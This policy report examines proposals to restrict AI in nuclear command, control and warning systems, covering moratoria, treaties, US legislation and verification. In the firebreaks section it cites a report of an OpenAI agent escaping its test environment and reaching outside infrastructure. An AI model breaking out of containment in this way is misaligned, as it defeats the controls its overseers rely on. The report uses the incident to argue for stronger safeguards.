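| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics | Classifying the test rocket as an attack |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying preparations for launch, identifying targets | Registering that the other side's forces have moved |
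| Very high | Autonomous retaliation | None, since nobody launches |

The framework's levels do not include sending launchers out of their garrisons or transmitting a nuclear warning. A panel using the framework would have to decide for itself where to place these actions, and could put them between "suggesting courses of action" and "autonomous retaliation". The mistake that started the crisis falls in the moderate category, even though every later move followed from it. Saltini notes, however, that an opaque, error-prone model for reading satellite images could be dangerous despite its narrow task, so a function that sounds low-risk would not automatically be exempt.

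Saltini says that states could develop the framework into a scoring system that identifies high-risk models, but she gives no weights or cut-off score. She is most worried about large language models and other general-purpose models built on deep learning (neural networks with many layers). She recommends that states keep these models out of "specific NC3 areas with the highest integration risks", but a later passage refers to NC3 systems as a whole. A language model could help route messages under the first wording but not under the second.

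Later work did not settle the threshold. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision making systems*, Saltini still lists setting thresholds as a future task and wants the European Union to lead the discussion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes similar work inside the US government. A national framework could help Washington decide what to pause, but another government would have no reason to accept its scores.

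### What would lift the pause

Saltini's report proposes keeping the moratorium until the models are "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model arrives at its answers, so this could amount to a permanent ban. On the report's web page, the moratorium would instead last until states have developed and agreed on a comprehensive risk framework. Diplomats could in principle do that in a year or two without any progress in the technology.

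A government deciding whether to join a moratorium would want to know whether it ends when participants agree on a framework or when AI models meet a technical condition. It is easier to persuade a defence ministry to accept a pause that ends with a framework, because the ministry would help write it, but such a pause is also easier to end too early. The technical condition protects better against a premature return, but a general who believes it can never be met has little reason to take the commitment seriously. A sensible compromise would be to set a fixed review date and continue the pause unless participants agree that specific models have passed specific tests.

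### Neural networks in critical functions

A commentary by Saltini, written before a 2023 Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting, calls for a moratorium on putting neural networks into critical NC3 systems until the technology is fully explainable. The moratorium would apply to fewer systems than a pause on the whole command system, but it would cover more technology, including even a small neural network that sorts radar tracks. The proposal is addressed to all nine nuclear-armed states, with talks among the five nuclear-weapon states as a first step.

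The commentary opens with a hypothetical false alarm in 2029. An American deep-learning system that has never made a mistake reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles. A human operator checks the finding but has no time for further verification, and the United States retaliates for an attack that never happened. This launch would have complied with a rule that required only a human in the loop. Saltini argues that the operator cannot make up for the technology's weaknesses, because nobody can find out why the network reached its conclusion, its training data are mostly synthetic, and an enemy may have tampered with them.

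This is a good argument for caution with neural networks, but the line would not have stopped the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which came from simulated attack data and a broken chip. It would also exclude a network that caught such faults, and it leaves "critical" undefined, as the 2022 formula does. The commentary also gives different conditions for ending the moratorium. In one passage, the moratorium lasts until there are formal regulations. In another, it could end after "substantial improvements" in interpretability and reliability, a much weaker requirement than full explanation.

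Saltini cites the 1992 American pause in nuclear testing as a precedent. The pause led to more experiments without nuclear explosions and more computer simulation, which made it easier for Washington to support a test-ban treaty. A pause is easier to keep when there is another way to do the job. Early-warning officers could keep using the older rule-based software, which already works, but they would forgo any improvement that a neural network might bring.

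A different article in War on the Rocks proposes a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch rather than a list of technologies. This would permit any AI that kept the whole system below the limit, but compliance would be hard to measure. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year (an invented figure) and accidental launches happened independently at a constant rate, a command system would need about 30,000 years without one before its record alone could show, with 95% confidence, that it met the limit. Engineers would have to estimate the risk from tests and simulations instead, and each government would be assessing its own system. The limit would also not directly cover accidental threats.

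### Automated signalling

As of early December 2026, no published call for a moratorium specifically on automated escalation signalling had been found. The closest text is the Arms Control Association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, which suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to "disallow AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation". Such actions would plausibly include an unauthorised alert or threat. But the editorial proposes only talks on firebreaks, and its separate call for a formal commitment concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons.

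Other proposals cover parts of the problem. The European Leadership Network proposes firebreaks that keep AI tools away from data and functions beyond their authorised role, though this would not stop a program whose authorised role was to move launchers. The Straits Times describes a proposal by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command system. Such an attack could easily look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously or deciding on nuclear use, and wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

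States may also have a reason to want automation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated its execution. A hypothetical question cannot show how a cabinet would act, but the finding affects what a pause should cover. A government could make such a threat itself and leave only the launch to a machine. A pause on signals sent by software would not cover that threat, so the text would also have to prohibit threats of automated launch.

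### What a signalling pause would have to define

A minimum text would have to settle at least the following points. The answers given here are a draft that no government has proposed.

1. **Signals.** The pause covers raising the readiness of nuclear forces, moving or dispersing their launchers, submarines and aircraft, sending a nuclear threat, and starting a cyberattack on another state's nuclear command system. It includes forces that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. It also forbids a government to threaten a launch that no person would have to approve.
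2. **Systems.** It applies to any software that can order or trigger one of these signals, whether or not anyone calls it AI. Warning software may still classify a rocket, but its output must not set forces in motion without a person in between.
3. **Human authorisation.** An officer with authority over the forces approves that particular move. A standing order from years before does not count. The European Leadership Network's minimum conditions for a human decision on nuclear use fit here too. The officer must know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge their assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard them. If nobody answers, the forces stay where they are.
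4. **Defensive alerts.** Software may sound internal alarms, wake crews and close blast doors without approval. Dispersal needs approval even when its purpose is to protect the forces.

Military planners would object most to requiring a person to approve the dispersal of mobile launchers, because dispersal protects the launchers from a surprise attack, even if an opponent may see it as preparation for one. A government that could not accept the delay might let a base commander give the approval instead of a distant headquarters, which would save time and still keep a person in the decision.

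A declaration would also need a start date and a review date. Verification is a separate problem, because outsiders have no public record of who or what ordered a launcher to move.

### The pause applied to the invented crisis

If both states keep the pause, the crisis unfolds as in the version with human review, and B's test rocket lands before B has finished considering a response. Weaker pauses can be tested by assuming that the rocket lands after 25 minutes, with an automated move still taking 2 minutes and a human review 15.

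A pause that exempted defensive dispersal would do much less. Software would have ordered the launchers, bombers and submarines to disperse by minute 6. Officers would review only A's nuclear warning and B's launch-on-warning readiness, and both reviews would be over by minute 21. They would have to decide while the rocket was still in the air and the other side's forces were already moving, which would make the alarm look more believable than it did at the start.

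The pause helps even if only one side adopts it. If only A does, and its officer wrongly approves the first move, B's bombers scatter at minute 17 and A's next review is unfinished when the rocket lands. If only B does, the exchange can get as far as A's submarines and nuclear warning at minute 19, but B's missiles do not reach launch-on-warning readiness before the facts are known. This is encouraging because states usually declare moratoria alone. However, a state that pauses alone would be at a disadvantage in a real attack, because its launchers would still be waiting for approval while its rival's were already moving.

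These results depend on officers taking the time to review each move. If they approved each one in 3 minutes, all four moves would be over in 12, and the pause would have done little more than require signatures. A minimum review time would prevent this between the United States and Russia or China, but not between India and Pakistan, where a government may have less than a minute to judge an incoming missile. For India and Pakistan, the useful part of the text is the default in the third point, which keeps forces still when nobody has had time to decide.

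## Proposals for binding rules

A government can drop a moratorium whenever it wants, as Russia did with its missile pledge in August 2025. States usually have to give notice before leaving a treaty, and all parties accept the same text, which would improve on the current mix of promises. The most prominent call for a treaty on AI in nuclear command came from a meeting near Rome in July 2026.

### The Rome Declaration

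Participants in a three-day meeting at Castel Gandolfo adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration. No government negotiated it and it has no legal force. More than 200 people attended the meeting, according to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons experts, religious leaders and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

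The participants declared that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. They also called for a treaty to keep people in meaningful control of nuclear weapons by banning the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch them.

The first of these bans one act outright. The second covers far more of the system but forbids only reckless uses of AI, so it implicitly permits careful ones. It also names "command, control, and launch systems" but not early warning, so a government could argue that its satellites and radars are exempt. Drafters would need to close that gap, since the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all arose in warning systems.

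### What "reckless" would have to mean

The declaration does not define "reckless". In criminal law, people generally act recklessly when they know of a serious and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. That standard would be hard to apply to a defence ministry, because it depends on what officials knew and their files are secret. It would also favour a ministry that never tested its software over one that found a fault and deployed it anyway, because the first could say it knew of no fault.

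Drafters could avoid this by listing precautions and treating the absence of any one of them as reckless. Nikita Gryazin's commentary on the declaration for the European Leadership Network supplies most of the material. He wants states to carry out fail-safe reviews, in which they examine their own safeguards against mistaken, unauthorised or manipulated nuclear use, and to repeat them as the technology changes. Adapted into a legal text, his ideas might require the following before an AI system performs any nuclear function:

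1. A review has tested whether someone could corrupt the system's data or outputs.
2. A named officer answers for the system.
3. People can interrupt or override it in the time available.
4. Decision-makers know which assessments came from AI and have the authority and time to disregard them.

In the hypothetical crisis between States A and B, A's dispersal program could pass the first two tests on paper. It would fail the third because the move takes two minutes, and nobody could realistically recognize it as a mistake and interrupt it in that time.

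Under the fourth condition, any AI in Pakistan's warning system would count as reckless if officers have 30 to 45 seconds to judge an incoming missile, because they would not have time to disregard the AI's output. But removing the AI would not give them more time. A fairer test would be whether the AI reduces the time they have.

The treaty would also add little to a political commitment if each state judged for itself whether it had met the conditions. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, which covers civil power stations, has a similar problem because many of its duties amount to taking "appropriate steps". It therefore requires parties to report on their safety measures to one another and answer questions. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes something comparable for nuclear AI. Military officials would report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations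 and how they limit the risks, and independent auditors would check their practices. The first reports would probably be bland, but over time they could clarify what counts as "reckless", because each government would see which precautions the others treat as normal.

### Chicago, firebreaks and outright prohibition

A year before the Rome meeting, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago. The declaration of the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) asks nuclear-armed states for "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of nuclear command and for more time to check whether information is reliable. It also calls for a "two-person rule", under which at least two people take part in any decision about using nuclear force. It does not call for an AI treaty.

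The two-person rule is more concrete than anything about AI in the Rome text. The United States would have to change its system to adopt it, since the president alone can order nuclear use. The rule would help more against a rash leader than against a false alarm, because both people would probably be relying on the same warning information.

Kimball argues that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, because states have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to the principle. He wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. He also suggests parallel technical talks on firebreaks.

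Kimball gives no design for these technical barriers, but the simplest would be to leave the software unconnected to the network that carries movement orders. State A's warning software could show its findings on a screen, and an officer would read them and enter any order at a separate terminal. If the software made a mistake or an intruder took it over, it could not send the launchers a movement order. Coded locks on American nuclear weapons restrict people in a similar way, because a crew cannot arm a locked weapon without a code from higher up.

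Gryazin bases his argument for several layers of firebreaks on a recent accident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached outside infrastructure. He takes the accident as evidence that a developer's assurances about how a model will behave are not enough, though not as proof that a language model could break into a nuclear command system. That is a good reason to put the barrier in the wiring rather than in the model's training. Military planners would worry that a barrier might block a valid order during a real attack, but that risk is smaller if the barrier stops only orders that originate in software.

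In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues call for a binding prohibition on AI making nuclear launch decisions "regardless of human oversight". That wording would outlaw a system that launches unless a supervisor stops it. They would also ban or tightly constrain AI advice on nuclear strategy, but they leave others to write the constraints. One weakness is that they define the weapons to be regulated as those that need machine learning to function, so a launch program built from fixed rules, like the early designs for Perimeter, might not be covered.

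| Proposal | Machine launch | Machine advice on nuclear use | Machine signalling | Integration without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago declaration, 2025 | Human control, two people | More time to check information | Not mentioned | General call for oversight |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025 | Ban | Ban or tight limits | Not mentioned | Separate testing standards |
| Rome Declaration, 2026 | Never the final decision | Ban if "reckless" | Ban if "reckless" | Ban |
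| Arms Control Association, 2026 | Binding human control | Reports and audits | Talks on firebreaks | Reports and audits |

### How much a treaty should forbid

A ban on machine launch has the best chance of wide acceptance because it is short and would not require most governments to give up anything they are known to want. It would also prohibit a future version of Perimeter before anyone builds it. The objection is that it would change very little, because it would not apply to the more likely accident, in which a president gives a lawful order based on a false warning. The states it matters for most would also be the hardest to persuade, since a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, as the Soviet Union did and North Korea does, has a reason to keep automatic retaliation available.

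A ban on AI advice would address the real danger more directly than a rule about the final decision, which would not stop a leader from simply following a machine's recommendation. But such a ban is hard to draft because there is no agreed line between a calculation and a recommendation. It could also remove useful checks, such as a program that detects when the displays and the raw sensor data disagree. It seems better to have a narrower rule that lets machine-learning systems report what the sensors show and flag faults, but not rank responses that include nuclear use.

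A binding rule that covered signalling would keep software from committing a state to a confrontation that no leader has chosen. Armed forces would object, as they would to a moratorium, because dispersal protects their launchers. A treaty could partly meet this objection by allowing automated dispersal once nuclear weapons have exploded on the state's own territory, an exception that a short moratorium text might not need. Dispersal could hardly start the crisis by then. The exception should not extend to launches, because that would recreate Perimeter without its duty officers.

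The Rome approach, which prohibits integration without safeguards, could cover all of these functions and still allow AI that catches errors. It would also need fewer amendments as the technology changes. Its weakness is that no government will admit to being reckless. If the treaty lacked the list of precautions, a ministry might use it to defend a bad system by presenting whatever it had already done as careful integration.

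A treaty could combine flat bans with the broader standard. A person would have to authorise every launch and every nuclear signal, whatever kind of software was involved, and the list of precautions would apply to warning and advice. This treaty would have prevented or slowed every move in the invented crisis, but it would be harder to negotiate than any single ban.

### The 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war

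The nearest binding precedent is the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971. It took effect the same day and has no end date. The two governments left their arsenals alone and dealt with accidents and misunderstandings. Each undertook to:

- maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons;
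- notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, and try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it;
- notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems, where this could lead to war;
- give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction;
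- act, in other unexplained nuclear incidents, in ways that make misinterpretation less likely.

The hotline between the two capitals is the main channel for urgent messages. The agreement does not provide for inspections, and the parties only commit to consulting on questions that arise and discussing amendments.

The first duty arguably covers AI already, since a state that let badly tested software control a launch would be doing little to guard against accidental use. But the phrase "as it deems necessary" lets each state decide what precautions it needs, and the duty applies only to use, so it does not restrict alerts or threats.

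The third duty is more useful for the invented crisis. If A and B had such an agreement, A would have to tell B immediately that its sensors had picked up an unidentified object, and B could answer that it was a test. An official might make that call within ten minutes, but A's software would have the launchers moving in two. The 1971 rules depend on events moving at a human pace, so a modern version would have to keep software from moving forces during the call.

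The agreement also shows how later agreements can build on a modest one. In 1985 the two countries added a "common understanding" to it through their joint arms control commission, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) set up a permanent office in each capital to handle notifications. Their 1988 agreement on missile launch notices, reprinted in Russian Life (2009), reaffirmed the 1971 duties. France and Britain made similar accident agreements with Moscow in the 1970s, and India and Pakistan made one with each other in 2007.

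### Four legal routes

A **stand-alone treaty** could define its own terms and admit all nine nuclear-armed states, but it would be slow. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and some never have. If a nuclear AI treaty had to wait for all nine nuclear-armed states, any one of them could block it. If it started with fewer, it would bind some states but not their rivals. U.S. ratification would require the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Gryazin thinks the Rome treaty deserves serious consideration but proposes that, in the meantime, states exchange information on their principles for human control and notify one another of exercises that involve autonomous systems.

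A **bilateral agreement** on the 1971 model could take effect on signature. American presidents can conclude some agreements without the Senate, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Act requires a treaty or a new law for any obligation that limits American forces in a "militarily significant" way. A duty to keep a person in the launch decision would probably fall below that threshold, since officials say it is already policy, but a ban on automated dispersal might not. The United States and China already have a common sentence on human control that an agreement could build on. However, a bilateral rule would not bind third countries, and each side might hesitate to accept limits that the third large nuclear power had not accepted.

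A **protocol to an existing treaty** would save negotiators from drafting a new one, but few treaties are suitable. New START has expired. An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the approval of a majority of its members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and three of the nine nuclear-armed states never joined. The 1971 agreement may be the best choice, because it already covers warning systems and the parties have already agreed to discuss amendments. The United States and Russia could add a sentence saying that the safeguards in the first duty include a human decision before any launch or change of alert, though this would not bind China, which is not a party.

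The last possibility is a **clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons**, if the long-running talks on those weapons ever produce one. A ban on machine launch would fit in such a treaty, because a machine that chose to fire a nuclear missile at a target would be an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense. Rules on AI advice and signalling would fit badly, because neither involves selecting and attacking a target. The clause might also give nuclear-armed states another reason to reject a treaty that could be useful for conventional weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include their nuclear ban in a broader programme for AI weapons but would leave testing standards to a standing international forum, because a fixed treaty would soon be out of date. That division would also suit a nuclear treaty, with the bans in the main text and the technical precautions in an annex that the parties update.

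A bilateral agreement looks like the most realistic first step. This approach has worked before in a period of deep mistrust, and it can start with duties that place little burden on either side.

### American law

A legislature can bind its own government without waiting for a rival to act. Congress has considered several bills that would ban machines from launching nuclear weapons, but it is not known to have enacted such a ban. It has enacted a statement of policy about nuclear AI and some reporting duties about autonomous weapons in general.

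The first prominent bill was the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced in April 2023. Its purpose, as quoted in The Verge, was to "prohibit the use of Federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon" with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control. A spending ban is a natural tool for Congress, which controls federal money, but a ban on spending "to launch" would apply only after the system had been paid for. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, interprets the bill as also barring federal funding for fully autonomous command systems, which would be a stronger rule. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

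In July 2024 Markey instead proposed an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. The amendment used the broad wording of 2022 and would have made it American policy to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use (Congressional Record, 2024). That December, Congress enacted a narrower provision, Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025.

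Section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, gives the section's heading as a "Sense of Congress", Congress's usual label for an opinion. The section is law in that Congress passed it and the president signed it, but it sets policy with the word "should" and contains no penalty or deadline.

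Supporters have described Section 1638 in stronger terms. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, claims that it keeps final authorisation under human control while allowing AI in early warning and communications. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats it as the policy that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima. However, Biden and Xi referred to the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas Section 1638 requires human action in carrying out a decision the president has already made. It also has no equivalent of Markey's term "informing".

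The enacted duties require the Pentagon to keep Congress informed about Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes three of them. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves, and give notice within 30 days when it waives the rules. None of these duties is specific to nuclear weapons, and the directive may change, since Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update it within 90 days.

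### The bills of 2026

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in 2026, and their nuclear provisions differ. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Sen. Slotkin's office, describes a ban on using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office, describes a bill that would also ban using AI for nuclear targeting. According to Defense One (2026), Gillibrand also wants the Pentagon to class nuclear missions among "high consequence" uses of AI, which would need written approval from an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This requirement would presumably apply to nuclear uses other than targeting and launch.

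Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, is about autonomous weapons and military AI generally. Commanders and operators would have to be able to understand, supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*. This is close to the third meaning of human control, oversight of the whole system. The bill would also create a central database of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety. That could be valuable for nuclear warning, where the public learned of past near misses mostly through leaks and declassified files. But because the bill covers the use of force, it might not extend to a false alarm that ends harmlessly.

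A clause in Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would bar an uncrewed weapon that loses communications from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. Perimeter, by contrast, treated a loss of communications as a reason to shift the launch decision to a bunker crew. The clause still would not prevent a machine from striking targets on a list that officers had approved years earlier, and nuclear war plans consist largely of such lists.

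Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the AI rules in the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 mostly follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and incorporate much of Kelly's proposal (described in O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee's text would categorically prohibit AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it leaves out Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion and mainly requires it to update its directive.

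| Measure | What it says about nuclear weapons and AI | Kind of text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch Act, 2023 | No federal money for launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control | Bill | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise safeguards or human action in carrying out presidential decisions | Statement of policy | Enacted |
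| Notices and reports on Directive 3000.09 | Nothing specific | Duty | Enacted |
| Slotkin bill | Ban on launch or detonation by AI | Bill | Not enacted |
| Gillibrand bill | Ban on targeting or launch by AI | Bill | Not enacted |
| Kelly bill | Nothing specific; human judgement over force | Bill | Partly absorbed into the Senate defence bill |
| Senate defence bill, fiscal 2027 | Ban on AI for the decision to launch or detonate | Bill | Under negotiation |

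Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 17 November, reports that the House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. A Senate motion to move towards debate failed that month with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed. At the time of the briefing, staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that they had not settled its contents in early December, and no final act had come to light by then. All unfinished bills expire on 3 January 2027. The ban could return even if this bill expires, because Democrats won both chambers in November, Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, and the committee's Republican majority had also accepted the text.

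If Congress enacts the ban, it would work when engineers design the systems, officials sign contracts for them and generals testify about them. No court could enforce it during the half hour of a missile's flight.

Guerra argues that such a law would also reassure China, and that Washington could pass it without first making the concessions over Taiwan that Beijing has demanded in return for nuclear talks. Chinese officials could read the statute and follow the hearings, but they could not inspect the software, and a later Congress could repeal the law. Guerra considers legislation essential but insufficient, and would add AI safety research and direct agreements with China, including on missile notifications.

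## Checking people, procedures and sites

A Chinese official can count American missile silos on satellite photographs, but can't tell from them whether an officer or a program decides when the bombers scatter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have no way to verify that humans control each other's nuclear weapons.

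Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks international agreements to limit AI in nuclear command are very unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify. Satellites can photograph a submarine being built in a shipyard, but not software being written indoors. Inspectors would not help much either, in his view, because they cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and a determined cheat could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any such agreement would be "fundamentally unverifiable" and that states should instead rely on restraint in their own systems.

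He is probably right about a ban on a kind of software. But many of the proposed duties concern people as well as software. Requiring an officer to approve every dispersal of launchers means having an officer on shift, a screen to read, training, and a barrier that holds the launchers back until approval arrives. Outsiders could check some of that without reading code, although the evidence would be weaker than a count of warheads.

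### The secrecy problem

Inspecting a command system can make it more vulnerable. A state that wants to kill an opponent's leaders before they can retaliate could use a list of command sites to choose targets. An inspector might learn how long an order takes to reach the forces or which communications link has no backup, and might leave a listening device behind. Even a government that keeps people in full control therefore has good reasons to refuse a visit, so a refusal would not show that it was cheating.

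Inspectors also can't check everything at one site, because a launch decision depends on many linked systems, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes. An inspector watching a president, for example, would learn nothing about a dispersal program at a missile base.

States have accepted sensitive disclosures before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states have revealed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. This precedent applies less well to mobile command posts, because they survive by staying hidden, whereas a missile base remains useful after a rival learns its location.

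### From duties to evidence

The table lists duties from proposed moratoria and treaties, each with something an outsider could observe. No government has agreed to such a list.

| Duty | Evidence | Way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A person authorises every launch | Published law and doctrine; a drill in which the officer refuses and nothing fires | Keep an automatic mode that visitors never see |
| A person authorises every alert or dispersal | Time between an event and the movement; duty rosters; approval logs | Have an officer approve everything within seconds; write the logs afterwards |
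| No link between warning software and the network that carries movement orders | Wiring plans; visits to command sites | Unplug the link before a visit; run it through an undeclared site |
| Leaders know which assessments came from AI | Training material; the screens in an exercise | Show visitors a different screen |
| A review before AI enters service | Summary of the findings; identity of the reviewers | Leave out the worst findings |
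| Regular reports on AI in nuclear functions | Comparison with budgets, contracts and job advertisements | Call the software something other than AI |
| Prompt notice of incidents | Comparison with movements the other side saw | Stay silent when nobody outside could have noticed |

Much of this evidence can expose a breach but cannot confirm compliance. In the invented crisis, State A's launchers leave their garrisons two minutes after State B's test rocket takes off. If B saw that, it would have strong evidence that no officer in A had spent fifteen minutes on the decision. But a departure after twenty minutes would not show that an officer had done so, because A could have programmed its software to wait. Imaging satellites also pass over a garrison only at intervals, so they would often miss the moment the launchers left.

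The third duty comes closest to traditional arms control, because a link can be a physical object that an inspector can trace. This is another argument for building a rule around firebreaks. However, one cable can carry many kinds of traffic, so a permitted cable may contain a forbidden route, and finding it would take more technical verification, using cryptographic or hardware checks.

### What arms control offers

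Arms control negotiators usually combine several sources of evidence. In a data exchange, each state declares what it has and where, then sends notifications to keep the declaration current. Each side checks the other's declaration against data from its national technical means, the treaty term for the satellites, radars and other sensors that a state operates itself. Inspectors check a sample on site. Under managed access, the host lets them see enough to answer their question and hides the rest.

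Not every treaty used all of these methods. Baker notes that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements of 1972 and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no inspections of their own. Satellites could do much of the monitoring because the weapons were large. To verify a rule about human control, governments would have to rely more on the other methods.

Baker compares three families of agreements, which cover the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet (later Russian) missiles, and nuclear tests. The strongest verification system in each family has had no known major failure, and these systems detected the few known attempts at serious violation. Earlier, weaker systems failed. International inspectors used to concentrate on the nuclear facilities that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, which persuaded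 governments to strengthen the rules.

An undeclared command site would pose a worse version of the same problem, because a secret computer leaves nothing like the particles that let a laboratory detect a secret uranium plant. Baker is fairly hopeful about verifying AI treaties, but he has in mind treaties on training large models with thousands of specialised chips, whereas a dispersal program might run on one ordinary machine.

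His history of how verification grew is more useful here. All the strongest systems followed weaker ones, and the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones. In the same way, the first visits under a nuclear AI agreement could be to a training centre or a retired command post, where a mistake about secrecy would do less harm.

### New START's inspections

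New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from February 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

New START's negotiators first had to agree on what to count. Under the earlier Moscow Treaty, each side had used its own method to decide which warheads were "deployed", much as states today use their own definitions of "human control". According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, New START had both sides count the re-entry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) actually mounted on each deployed missile. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, although neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day. The bomber count was inaccurate,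 but both sides could check it. A rule on AI might need a similarly crude measure, such as treating a site as automated whenever any cable joins the warning computers to the movement-order network, whether or not software uses it.

Under New START, each side used the other's notifications to decide where to point its satellites. A party had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, and to report within five days when a missile came out of its launcher. Every missile, launcher and bomber carried a unique identifier, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. The parties also exchanged flight data from up to five missile launches a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

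Under New START, each country could make 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under the 1991 START treaty. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides these into ten visits to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones. The inspectors named the base after they had arrived in the country, and the base then had to stop moving the weapons they had come to inspect. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inspectors at a missile base could pick one missile and count its warheads. The operators did not know in advance which missile inspectors would pick, so an extra warhead on any of them could be discovered.

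The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count the covered objects without learning the warheads' design. If the host said that an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could test the claim with radiation detectors. This kind of managed access would partly work in a command centre, where a host could blank the screens and still let an inspector see who was on duty and where a cable ended. It would not work for software, because covering the software would hide what the inspector needed to check.

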